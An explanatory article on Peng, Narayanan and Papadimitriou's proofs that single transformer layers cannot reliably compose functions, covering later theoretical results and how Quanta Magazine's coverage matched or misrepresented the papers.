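# How Christos Papadimitriou's proofs about the limits of transformers were received in the press and in research

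## What did Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou prove?

The transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models, the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models sometimes give fluent answers that contradict their training data or the text they were given, which researchers call hallucination. In February 2024 the computer scientists Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou offered a mathematical reason for some of these errors. They proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that a single transformer layer cannot reliably combine two facts when the lists of facts are long enough. Quanta Magazine, a science publication, reported the result to general readers in January 2025, and theorists have extended it to models with many layers.

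Binghui Peng and Christos Papadimitriou worked at Columbia University and Srini Narayanan at Google DeepMind, where Papadimitriou was also a visiting scientist. Papadimitriou's field is computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. The three posted their paper as a preprint in February 2024 and published it at that year's Conference on Language Modeling (COLM). They asked whether hallucination has a root cause in the transformer design itself. Theorists had already found tasks that a single transformer layer cannot do, such as spotting three numbers in a list whose sum is a multiple of some large number. The three researchers wanted an impossible task closer to what people use language models for.

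### Layers, heads and two-step questions

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. An attention layer gives each position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions. To find the weights, the model computes a score between that position's vector and every other vector, raises e to the power of each score, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to one. This step, called the softmax, makes positions with high scores dominate the average.

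Each attention head computes one such average. A layer has H heads in parallel, each with an output of length d, and every number has p bits of precision. A combining function then merges the heads' outputs at each position.

A forward pass is one run of the text through all the layers, and it produces one new token. Steifer (2024), in *Chopin’s mother, ChatGPT and theoretical computer science*, describes a loop in which the new token is added to the end of the text and the longer text goes back through the model. In chain of thought, the model uses this loop to write out intermediate steps before its answer, and later forward passes can draw on those steps.

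Function composition means applying one lookup to the result of another. Peng and colleagues begin with an example from an earlier paper on hallucination, in which a model gave the wrong birthday for Frédéric Chopin's father. The prompt had stated that the father's name was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771. Answering correctly meant applying the function "birthday of" to the result of "father of".

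In the formal version, the prompt spells out two lookup tables in simple sentences. The first table, g, might give each person's mother, and the second, f, each mother's profession. The prompt ends with a question whose answer is f(g(x)), such as the profession of John's mother. Each table covers n items, where n is the domain size. A layer solves the problem if its output at the position of the question is the right answer for every such prompt.

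### Theorem 1

The main result, Theorem 1, compares the capacity of the layer with the size of the tables. With logarithms to base two, a layer cannot solve function composition if

H(d + 1)p < n log n.

Write R for the shortfall, n log n − H(d + 1)p. Over random tables and questions, the layer then answers wrongly with a probability of at least

R / (3n log n).

n log n is the number of bits needed to write down table f in full, and H(d + 1)p is the number that the layer's heads can carry from that table to the position of the answer. Theorem 1 is thus a lower bound, a proof that a task needs at least a certain amount of some resource. It concerns expressivity, because it shows that no choice of internal settings lets the layer succeed, so better training cannot help. A larger combining function cannot help either, because the proof already allows that function to perform any computation.

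### Faye, Grace and Xavier

The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits separate parties must exchange to compute an answer. The parties have unlimited computing power, and only their communication is measured. Faye holds table f, Grace holds table g, and Xavier holds the item x, which the other two may also know. Faye and Grace can each send a message to Xavier but not to each other, and Xavier must then work out f(g(x)). The problem is to find how many bits Faye must send, without counting Grace's.

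Grace can send g(x), which tells Xavier which entry of f to look up. Faye doesn't know g(x), so her message has to cover every entry. With four items, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible tables, and Faye needs 8 bits to identify one. There are only 128 possible 7-bit messages, so by the pigeonhole principle Faye must send the same message for at least two different tables. Those tables differ in at least one entry, and if Grace's table points to that entry, Xavier can't tell which of the two answers is right. For n items there are nⁿ possible tables, and Faye needs n log n bits.

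If Faye's message is R bits too short, Xavier lacks, on average, at least R/n bits about the entry he needs, because a random g makes every entry equally likely to be the one he needs. Fano's inequality, a standard result that converts missing information into a minimum rate of error, then gives an error probability of at least R/(3n log n). This bound is close to the best possible for this puzzle, because Faye could send most of the table exactly and leave out the last few entries. Xavier would then go wrong only on those entries, at a rate about three times the bound.

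It remains to turn a transformer layer into a conversation of this kind. Suppose that some layer did solve function composition. Faye, Grace and Xavier write a prompt together, each supplying the sentences about their own part, and set out to compute what the layer would output at the position of the question. For one head, the weighted average is a fraction, and its numerator and denominator are both sums over all positions in the text. Both sums therefore split into three shares:

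(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′).

F is the sum of the vectors from Faye's sentences, each multiplied by its weight before the division, and F′ is the sum of those weights. Faye can work out both alone, because they depend only on Faye's own sentences and on the vector at the question's position, which all three know. F consists of d numbers and F′ is a single number, so with H heads and p bits per number, Faye's message is H(d + 1)p bits long. Xavier adds up the shares, divides, and applies the combining function to get the answer. If H(d + 1)p is smaller than n log n, Faye's message is shorter than the pigeonhole argument allows, so no such layer can exist.

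The exponentials in F and F′ can outgrow p bits, and later work handles this more carefully. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, have the parties first agree on the highest score and subtract it from all the others. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, use the same kind of argument for a related task, but the sender transmits the ratio F/F′ and the logarithm of F′, rounded to 3p bits. Such fixes increase the number of bits by a modest factor, and the argument still holds.

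### How large the tables must be

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou give no worked example, so the figures here are an added illustration. The largest model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, had 96 heads per layer, each with an output of 128 numbers. At an assumed 16 bits per number, one layer passes 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The theorem then applies from about n = 14,350, or a prompt with about 28,700 facts, half in each table. At n = 20,000, table f takes about 285,750 bits to write down, R is about 87,600, and the layer must get at least 10% of questions wrong. The guaranteed error rate reaches about 25% at n = 50,000, but always stays below one third because R is always smaller than n log n. If each number took 3p bits instead of p, the starting point would rise from 14,350 to about 39,000.

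The statement of Theorem 1 describes the d in these calculations as the embedding dimension, which was 12,288 in GPT-3, but the definitions and the proof use it for the length of one head's output. Peng and colleagues write that their results take hold once the domain is larger than the "dimension parameters", which they put in the hundreds. That estimate fits a layer with one head, for which the same arithmetic gives a threshold of about 260 entries, but with 96 heads the threshold is in the thousands.

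The theorem assumes random tables, and real ones usually are not random. If every mother on the list were a doctor, Faye could convey the whole of f in a few words. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou note that for a more predictable table, its entropy, a measure of how much information it holds, replaces n log n. Real layers may also be much weaker than the bound allows. The puzzle permits any encoding of a table, however clever, whereas a head can only add up weighted vectors, and the three warn that lower bounds of this sort often greatly overestimate what the devices they describe can do. A particular layer could fail on far smaller tables, but the theorem cannot show that it does.

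### A lookup without its key

Grace's table plays almost no part in the proof, since sending g(x) to Xavier doesn't count toward the communication total. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou acknowledge in a remark after the theorem that one can argue they prove the impossibility of evaluating the single function f. They give the example of a prompt that lists the birthplaces of many famous people and ends by asking for Einstein's. The same reasoning applies to this prompt, as long as the answer must appear at the last token.

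Attention is good at looking things up in the prompt, but when the first layer runs, the last position holds only a question mark and nothing about Einstein. Its scores against the entries in the list are the same whichever person the question names, so each head blends the whole list in one fixed way, and the few numbers that come out would have to preserve every birthplace. In function composition, the missing information is g(x). The position that holds "John" cannot pick out Helen's profession before the name Helen has reached it. For the conference version, Peng and colleagues moved the answer's position from "John" to the question mark or an end-of-text marker, so that even x is absent there.

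The barrier does not apply when a position already holds the key. Bhattamishra and colleagues constructed a small one-layer transformer that returns the symbol at any requested place in a list, provided that the last token gives the place. The model's width grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025) found in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* that one small layer can retrieve an entry when the key and its value share a position, but not when they occupy neighbouring positions, as words in a sentence do. In training experiments with 100 entries and 1,000 possible symbols, one-layer models learned the shared-position task almost perfectly once their vectors had 16 or more numbers, while accuracy on the neighbouring-position task stayed below 1%.

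A second layer removes the obstacle, because its scores can depend on what the first layer fetched. In the Chopin example, suppose that each fact occupies one position. In the first layer, the position that holds "Chopin" puts its weight on the entry for Chopin's father and retrieves the name Nicolas. In the second layer, that position's vector contains "Nicolas", which matches the right entry in the table of birthdays, so the position retrieves the date. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues state in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) that a two-layer transformer can solve function composition. They also extend the one-layer limit to numbers of unlimited precision, provided that the size of the combining function is capped. Their proof treats composition as the lookup of a single entry, much as in the remark about Einstein.

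Transformers can learn this method through training. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer on prompts that each contained five two-step chains. For the first several hundred training steps, the model guessed among the five possible endings. After about 800 steps, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The first layer had learned to copy each key into the position of its value, the second to fetch the intermediate item, and the third to use that item to fetch the final answer. Keys and values sat in separate positions, so the model needed a layer for copying in addition to the two for fetching.

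Both the proof and the limit fail when a second layer is added. After one layer, the positions that hold Faye's sentences can contain information from Grace's, so Faye and Grace can in effect have the conversation that the puzzle forbids. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that communication arguments like the ones they use for one layer cannot exist for two. Chen, Peng and Wu needed a new communication model and a harder task to prove limits for deeper models in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024).

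### The six prompts and the claim about hallucination

In an appendix to the paper, Peng and colleagues report how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Bard handled six short prompts. They ran these tests before January 21, 2024, let the chatbots reason step by step, and reported only the final answers.

| Question, in paraphrase | Correct answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
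| Where is Ken relative to Xaive, given three compass directions? | Northwest | East | Northeast | Not enough information |
| Is Amy further from Ben or from Cindy? | Cindy | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| What is the age gap between Jan and John? | 6 years | 8 days | 8 years | 8 years |
| Is Alice younger than Tim, if both have Bob as an older brother? | Not enough information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does Aig have grandchildren, given the names of Aig's parent and son? | Not enough information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
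| Does Aya have a grandchild, if Aya's child Bob is Cindy's mother? | Yes | Not enough information | Yes | No |

One of the 18 answers is right. In the conference version, which dates the tests to before March 26, 2024, GPT-4 also answers the question about Alice and Tim correctly.

The authors call this evidence anecdotal, and it is only loosely related to Theorem 1. Each prompt contains two or three facts, but for a layer like GPT-3's the theorem applies only when there are thousands. The chatbots had many layers and could write out intermediate steps, and the theorem covers neither. Two of the six questions have no answer in the text, so they test whether a model notices that information is missing. The authors describe the answers as typical but do not say how often they ran each prompt.

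Peng and colleagues acknowledge in the discussion at the end of the paper that their theorem holds only for a single layer, only when the domain is large relative to the layer, and with an error probability that is above zero but not one. They describe complexity results of this kind as "mere warnings". In the introduction they are bolder, writing that language models cannot compose functions reliably, that they have proved this, and that "function composition is an inherent weakness of the Transformer architecture". Theorem 1 does not support such a broad claim. For models with many layers, they suspect that the same weakness persists, and they give a separate argument about longer chains of steps that rests on an unproven conjecture.

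The theorem does not cover the Chopin error. The prompt supplied both facts needed to answer the question, and two layers can in principle combine them, so the information bottleneck in a single layer cannot explain why a full-sized model got the date wrong. The paper's introduction mentions another possible cause, unrelated to composition. A language model has to produce a next token even when no candidate is clearly the most probable, and one wrong token can lead to more.

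## How do the results fit with other proofs about transformers?

Theorem 1 covers a single layer. For models with many layers, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou relied on an earlier result by other researchers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, in one forward pass, solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. Complexity theorists call this class TC⁰.

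### Shallow circuits

A circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't need each other's outputs can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than some power of that length. The gates are threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a set number. A five-input AND gate, for example, is a threshold gate that checks whether the count is at least five.

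Transformers fit this description because each layer performs the same few arithmetic steps at every position at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the field by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), outlines the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each step of each layer and then joins the circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. The averages over the whole text require threshold gates.

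Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the number of bits of precision grows with the logarithm of N, the number of tokens in the text. A number can then store a position in the text, but a vector cannot store the whole text. In *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, Chiang (2024) extended the limit to precision far beyond anything practical, so it does not depend on coarse rounding. The proof covers only a single forward pass, so it does not apply to a model that reads its own output back.

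The title refers to Merrill and Sabharwal's speculation that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallel computation makes transformers quick to train at a large scale. They also suggest, without evidence, that such limits could help a model learn by narrowing the range of solutions it can express.

Theorists usually have to assume a conjecture to show that a problem lies outside TC⁰. L is the class of problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and P is the class it can solve in a time bounded by some power of that length. TC⁰ lies inside L, and L lies inside P, but Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that nobody knew whether L is larger than TC⁰, or whether P is larger than L. If TC⁰ and P differ, one-pass transformers cannot solve every system of linear equations or check every sentence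 against every grammar once the inputs are long enough, though small inputs may still be easy.

For at least one problem, computing the permanent, transformers' limits can be proved without relying on a conjecture. The permanent is a number computed from a square table like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Allender proved in 1999 that it lies outside a stricter version of TC⁰, in which a very fast program can describe the circuit for each input length. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that transformers also fall within this stricter version. Together, these results mean that no single one-pass transformer can compute permanents of every size.

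### Theorem 3 and the tasks it rules out

Peng and colleagues base their own multi-layer result on a weaker fact, that a computer can carry out a forward pass with logarithmic memory. They say this is "not a new result", because it follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's limit, but they give a short argument for it. To compute one output of the first layer, a program goes through the text position by position and adds each contribution to a running total. It stores only the totals and a few counters, and a counter that goes up to N takes about log N bits. Storing all the first layer's outputs would take too much memory, so the program recomputes each one when the second layer needs it. Every further layer adds another set of nested loops, which makes the program much slower but adds only a fixed multiple of log N to its memory.

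A model with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot do any task that needs more than logarithmic memory. Theorem 3 gives four main examples.

| Task | Question | Conjecture needed |
|---|---|---|
| Derivability | Can a chain of permitted steps lead from a starting point to a goal? | L ≠ NL |
| 2-SAT | Can a list of conditions of the form "A or B" all hold at once? | L ≠ NL |
| Horn-SAT | Can a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C" all hold at once? | L ≠ P |
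| Circuit evaluation | What does a circuit described in the prompt output? | L ≠ P |

NL is the class of problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve if it may guess at each step and needs only one series of guesses to succeed. Derivability belongs to NL because such a machine can guess each next step while remembering only its current position. Theorem 3 also covers systems of equations about odd and even numbers, assuming a separate conjecture.

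Nobody had proved either conjecture in the table as of August 2026. Kolaitis and Sengupta list L ≠ P as unproven. A proof of L ≠ NL would also have proved L ≠ P, because NL lies between L and P.

Theorem 3 adds no new impossible tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal's limit excludes the same four tasks on weaker assumptions, because TC⁰ lies inside L. Theorem 3's new contribution is the link to compositional tasks. Peng and colleagues believe that the theorem "goes a long way towards explaining" the failures in *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues' 2023 experiments on multiplication, a puzzle about sums, and logic puzzles.

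That link is weak for two of the three tasks. Peng and colleagues treat multiplication as a case of circuit evaluation, but Theorem 3 concerns arbitrary circuits described in the prompt. Multiplication needs only one known circuit for each length of number, and it has long been known to lie in TC⁰. The goal of the sum puzzle is to pick numbers from a list of whole numbers so that their total is as large as possible, without taking two neighbours. A program can find this total in one pass by tracking the best total that includes the latest number and the best that leaves it out. If the numbers are small, this takes only logarithmic memory. Logic puzzles are a better match, because their general form is at least as hard as Horn-SAT.

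Yuan and colleagues make a similar mistake about addition when they write that transformers of fixed depth cannot add numbers with many digits, because a carry must pass through the columns one at a time. A carry reaches a column exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. A shallow circuit can check this for all columns at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report a proof that transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their vectors may grow with the length of the input. Membership in TC⁰ therefore cannot explain errors in addition or multiplication.

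### A limit for many layers without a conjecture

Peng returned to the problem without Papadimitriou, and in December 2024 Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu posted what they describe as the first unconditional lower bound for transformers with several layers. The result on the permanent also doesn't rely on unproven conjectures, but it requires one fixed model to handle every input length, while Chen, Peng and Wu allow a different model for each length.

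Their task is a chain of L lookups, where L is also the number of layers. For example, when L is 2, a prompt might list the city where each woman lived in each year, then everyone's mother, and end with a query made up of the name John and the year 1990. The model has to find John's mother, then use her name and the year to find the city where she lived. In longer chains, every lookup after the first combines the previous result with another part of the query.

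The order of the prompt makes this hard. Most chatbots use decoder-only transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The table of cities is needed last but comes first, so its positions never receive the name John or the year.

Chen and colleagues replace Faye, Grace and Xavier with L + 2 players, arranged in the order of the prompt. Each table has its own player, as does the starting item, and the last player holds the query and must give the answer. One round of conversation stands for one layer. In each round, every player sends everything they have learned to the players earlier in the prompt, who reply. A reply consists of partial sums like Faye's F and F′, and is at most 2Hdp bits long for each token the asking player holds. The asking player keeps the replies, but the players who sent them forget what they were told. Players therefore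 keep only information that comes from earlier in the prompt, as in a decoder.

Chen and colleagues prove this by finding different inputs that the players cannot tell apart. After each round, they choose a large set of possible contents for the early tables, all of which lead to exactly the same messages for the players further along. To do this, they add one table per round, sort the possible contents by the messages they would produce, and keep a large group that produces the same ones. The messages do not depend on the table just added, because the later players cannot yet distinguish its remaining versions and so make the same next requests for all of them. If the messages did depend on that table, the groups could shrink too fast.

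The proof extends the pigeonhole argument about Faye's message to L rounds. After those rounds, many versions of the largest table still look identical to the last player. The possible questions cover so many of the table's entries that two of these versions must differ on an entry that some question asks about. The last player gives the same answer to that question for both versions, so the answer is wrong for at least one.

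The resulting theorem rules out L-step composition for a decoder with L layers whenever

Hdp ≤ N^(2^(−4L)),

provided that L is very small compared with N. One more layer makes the task easy. In a model with L + 1 layers, the last position can fetch the starting item in the first layer and perform one lookup in each of the others. One head per layer is enough, and the vectors need to grow only with a power of log N, whereas a model with L layers must grow with a power of N itself. An encoder, in which every position can see the whole text, needs only about 2 log L + 1 layers, because all positions can follow the chain at once and double the distance covered with each layer. A single decoder layer that writes out intermediate steps can also solve the task.

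For a model with GPT-3's dimensions, Hdp is 96 × 128 × 16 = 196,608. The theorem applies to one layer only when the prompt has at least 196,608¹⁶ tokens, or about 2^281, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For two layers, the minimum is about 2^4500 tokens. At a prompt length of a million tokens, the theorem covers only one-layer models whose Hdp is 2 or less. The theorem separates designs in principle, but it does not limit any real model. Chen and colleagues offer it as a theoretical justification for the failures in *Faith and Fate*, but these numbers do not support that.

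The true limits may be much tighter than those the formula gives. With L = 1, the task is to fetch one entry from a table when the last position does not hold the key. The argument behind Theorem 1 already shows that the same GPT-3 layer cannot do this with a table of about 14,350 entries.

### A different attention layer

Peng and colleagues end their paper with the challenge of designing an efficient attention layer to which neither of their arguments applies. The proof of Theorem 1 works because attention is a sum that splits into separate shares for Faye, Grace and Xavier. They suggest an operation in which the order or grouping of the terms matters, or one that needs more than logarithmic memory. They also warn that such a layer would not necessarily perform better.

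Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues proposed one alternative in 2025, Strassen attention, which scores triples of positions instead of the pairs used in ordinary attention. For a position i, it weights every pair of positions j and k by adding up how well i matches j, j matches k, and k matches i. Suppose position i holds "John", j holds the fact that John's mother is Helen, and k holds Helen's profession. The triple then gets a high score, and a single head can retrieve the profession.

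Scoring triples takes a lot of computation. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *POLY-ATTENTION*, found that the match between k and i is unnecessary. Without it, the layer can first compute a weighted sum over every k for each j and then a weighted sum over every j for each i. Each stage takes about N² steps, the same as ordinary attention. They call this design tree-attention and extend it to longer chains.

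| Attention type | Functions that one layer can compose | Approximate time for N tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cannot compose two | N² |
| Tensor, scoring triples directly | Two | N³ |
| Strassen | Two | N^2.37 in theory, N^2.81 with a more practical algorithm |
| Tree | Any fixed number | N² |

Tree-attention only partly meets the challenge. It saves layers, but its two stages resemble two ordinary attention steps in a row, and an ordinary two-layer transformer can already compose two functions. A program can compute tree-attention with the same kind of nested loops, so the argument from logarithmic memory still applies and Theorem 3 rules out the same tasks as before.

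### Cheaper layers and hybrid models

Many recent models have changed attention to reduce the computation it needs. Recurrent networks, state-space models such as Mamba, and linear attention read the text from left to right and keep a summary of fixed size, so they do not have to look back at every position. Zubić and colleagues extended the composition argument to these designs, proving that a one-layer state-space model needs an impractically large state to compose functions over large domains.

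Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, studied an even simpler task. The input is a string of bits followed by a number i, and the answer is the i-th bit. Because i comes last, a fixed-size summary has to preserve the whole string, just as Faye's message had to preserve her whole table. One small layer of ordinary attention can do the task, but they proved that no fixed number of small recurrent, state-space or left-to-right linear-attention layers can, even with unlimited precision. In their training experiments, versions of these designs with up to four layers failed in every run at a length of 64 bits. When i comes first, one recurrent layer is enough but an ordinary transformer needs two layers, so the transformer is not better at every form of lookup.

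Hybrid models mix layers of ordinary attention with layers of linear attention. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, adapted Chen, Peng and Wu's proof to these models. Three layers of ordinary attention can do two-step composition, but one such layer followed by 4,096 layers of linear attention cannot if the prompt is long enough. With GPT-3's dimensions, the prompt would have to be about 2^18,000 tokens long. Ye and colleagues say that the practical implications need testing.

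*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) proves a limit that takes effect much sooner. The proof covers a single hybrid block, with one layer of ordinary attention and several recurrent layers. Kimi K3, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra are built from such blocks. To compose two functions over n items, a block needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as the square root of n. Capacity here is roughly the product of the block's width, its precision and the number of layers after the attention layer. If the unstated constant in this bound is about one, a block with vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits would reach the limit only with billions of items. Real models also stack many blocks, which the proof doesn't cover.

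Small trained models had difficulty much earlier. In experiments with synthetic data, existing types of hybrid block struggled to compose more than one function. Eitan and colleagues then let the layers that use less computation follow a chain of stored entries. After fetching one position, these layers could also fetch the positions it had attended to. Blocks that could follow chains of up to four steps learned to compose that many functions almost perfectly, but struggled with longer compositions.

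### Open problems

Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia call Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem a "breakthrough", but point out that its proof needs a cap on precision. Nobody has a comparable lower bound for several layers of ordinary attention with unlimited precision. Lower bounds for encoders are hard to prove for a different reason. Chen and colleagues show that an encoder can imitate certain shallow circuits using six layers for each level of gates, so even a modest lower bound for an 18-layer encoder would imply new limits on three-level circuits. Theorists have failed to prove such limits for decades.

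Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou suggest using a version of communication complexity whose players are as limited as real attention heads, which might yield bounds that apply at realistic sizes. Kolaitis and Sengupta see the central challenge as connecting worst-case proofs to the behaviour of trained models. A lower bound shows that a model must fail on some inputs, but users may rarely or never type them. A proof that suitable settings exist also does not guarantee that training will find them.

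## How did Quanta Magazine and its readers present the results?

On January 31, 2025, the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy presented the proofs to a general audience in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. Ananthaswamy connects experiments in which language models failed at multiplication and logic puzzles with proofs that transformers cannot solve certain problems. He concludes that language models only match patterns they have seen, within mathematical limits, and that it may be time to consider other designs.

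The article quotes four researchers. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI describes the experiments, and Binghui Peng describes the proofs. Andrew Wilson of New York University, who was not involved in the work, says it should help researchers decide whether to keep building on transformers. Haotian Ye, a doctoral student at Stanford, explains a proof about chain of thought. Ananthaswamy mentions Papadimitriou once, as one of Peng's advisers, and does not quote him.

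Papadimitriou did comment on the result in the original paper's closing discussion, which is more guarded. Peng and colleagues write there that problems that are hard in theory often become hard in practice at modest sizes, but that the opposite is also common. Their example is 3SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions of the form "A or B or C" can all hold at once. 3SAT is a standard hard problem, yet after decades of work on algorithms, programs can solve some very large cases.

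### The experiments in *Faith and Fate*

Ananthaswamy opens with a puzzle that the magazine Life International ran in December 1962. Its 15 sentences describe five houses of different colours, whose residents differ in nationality, pet, drink and brand of cigarette. Readers must work out who owns the zebra. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on puzzles of this kind, on multiplying numbers of up to five digits, and on the puzzle about picking non-neighbouring numbers with the largest sum.

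To measure difficulty, they drew each problem as a computation graph, in which each intermediate result is a node with arrows to the results that depend on it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. One node holds 7 × 9 = 63, which splits into a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. Another holds 7 × 4 = 28. Adding the carried 6 gives 34, and the last node joins 34 and 3 into 343. The problem's depth is the longest path through the graph, and its width is roughly the number of results a solver has to keep track of at once.

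Accuracy fell steeply as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues report that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. The other scores in this table come from Quanta Magazine.

| Problem | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three digits × three digits | GPT-4 | 59% |
| Four digits × four digits | GPT-4 | 4% |
| Puzzle with two houses, two attributes each | GPT-4 | 100% |
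| Puzzle with four houses, four attributes each | GPT-4 | 10% |
| Puzzle with five houses, five attributes each | GPT-4 | 0% |
| Four digits × three digits, after extra training | GPT-3 | 2% |

All of these scores come from models of 2023 and are no guide to what leading models can do now.

The last row comes from a test of whether the models simply lacked practice. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 sum puzzles and 41,000 logic puzzles. The multiplications used numbers of up to four digits, and the product of the two digit counts was at most nine, so GPT-3 practised multiplying three digits by three and two by four, but not four by three. It answered new problems of the familiar sizes almost perfectly and failed on larger ones.

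They also trained GPT-3 on scratchpads, which are worked solutions that spell out the computation graph step by step. Again it did almost perfectly on familiar sizes and failed on deeper or wider problems. They then kept training on multiplication long after accuracy had levelled off, because networks sometimes learn a general rule only then. This cost $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for scratchpads, and did not help. Ananthaswamy leaves out both tests, although the scratchpad result is the paper's best evidence that showing a model the steps may not teach it the method.

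Dziri and colleagues propose that a model recalls pieces of worked solutions from its training and strings them together instead of carrying out the method, which they call "linearized subgraph matching". To test this, they took each intermediate result in a model's solution, along with all the steps leading up to it, and counted how often the same piece occurred in the training data. Pieces that led to right answers occurred much more often than pieces that led to wrong ones. In one test of GPT-3 on four-digit by two-digit products, a size left out of the training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the written steps, so the model had evidently reached many of them some other way.

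This evidence is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it. A model that had learned the method imperfectly would also do best on the steps it had been trained on most. Dziri and colleagues write only that pattern matching "may be the cause" of the correct answers, and they could not check this because they had no access to the internal workings of OpenAI's models.

Their paper also has a mathematical part, which Ananthaswamy does not discuss. Suppose that each step of a calculation goes wrong with probability ε, and that a solver that has gone wrong returns to the right value by luck with probability at most c per step. Over a long chain, accuracy falls to c/(c + ε) or lower. If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, that limit is about 9%. The argument applies to a solver of any design, provided that its error rate stays constant and it does not check its work.

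Peng and his co-authors prove that a network of a given size has no settings that work. Dziri and colleagues instead asked why models fail at tasks for which good settings exist, and they write that all of their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express.

### How the article matches the papers

Ananthaswamy blurs this distinction by presenting the proofs as another way to understand why language models did badly in Dziri's experiments. Peng and colleagues warn in a footnote that function composition and compositionality "are further than they seem", since composition is a specific mathematical operation and compositionality is an informal and much broader category. Ananthaswamy uses "compositional task" for both, which makes the link between the proofs and the experiments look closer than it is.

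The distinction matters in one of the article's own examples, in which Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 20 digits, with extra information attached to each digit about its position. The model then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model trained without the extra information. Changing how the digits were presented was enough to raise the accuracy, so no mathematical limit of the transformer can have caused the second model's failure.

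In Quanta Magazine, Peng summarizes the one-layer proof by saying that the layer fails if its "total number of parameters", the numbers set in training, is smaller than the domain. The limit in Theorem 1 instead depends on how many bits attention can carry. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, or about 1.8 billion per layer. By Peng's summary, the limit would apply to one of these layers only when the tables had more than 1.8 billion entries, but by the theorem it applies from about 14,350. The simplification makes the one-layer result sound far weaker than it is. It probably comes from the paper, which also refers loosely to a domain "larger than the parameters of the Transformer layer". Ananthaswamy makes a smaller mistake in defining the domain size as a number of bits, when it is the number of items in each table.

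Ananthaswamy makes the opposite error about deeper models, overstating what was proved. After describing the December 2024 proof by Chen, Peng and Wu, he writes that some compositional problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". The proof holds only for a fixed number of layers and only when the model answers directly, so it does not show that any task is beyond all transformers. Peng's next comment in the article correctly explains that larger models can solve harder problems, but the problems can grow as well. Near the end, Ananthaswamy writes more carefully that one can always find tasks beyond "a given system's abilities". That is true of any machine with fixed memory and a fixed amount of time, not just transformers.

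Ananthaswamy's conclusion that chain of thought merely allows "more sophisticated pattern matching" is his interpretation, and none of the proofs support it. The proofs do not involve training data. The idea comes from how Dziri and colleagues interpreted their experiments, and Ananthaswamy extends it to methods and models they did not test. It also fits poorly with the proof Ye describes earlier in the article, which shows that written steps let a transformer solve problems from a harder class. Peng and colleagues do prove a limit on chain of thought, which Ananthaswamy does not mention. They show that a single layer needs many written steps to follow a long chain of lookups through large tables.

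The article also describes chain of thought as a worked solution that the user supplies in the prompt. By January 2025, OpenAI's o1 was writing its own long chains of thought before answering. Ananthaswamy lists o1 among the largest language models but does not discuss this difference.

Much of the article is accurate. Ananthaswamy notes that modern models have scores of layers and that the practical meaning of the one-layer proof was unclear. He distinguishes the earlier multi-layer result, which rests on a conjecture, from the later one, which does not. He says that the Chopin error was only "possibly" a failure of composition. He also writes that "this is not the end of LLMs", and his section on chain of thought includes Ye's warning that proving a model could do something does not mean that a trained model will do it.

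### Two earlier presentations

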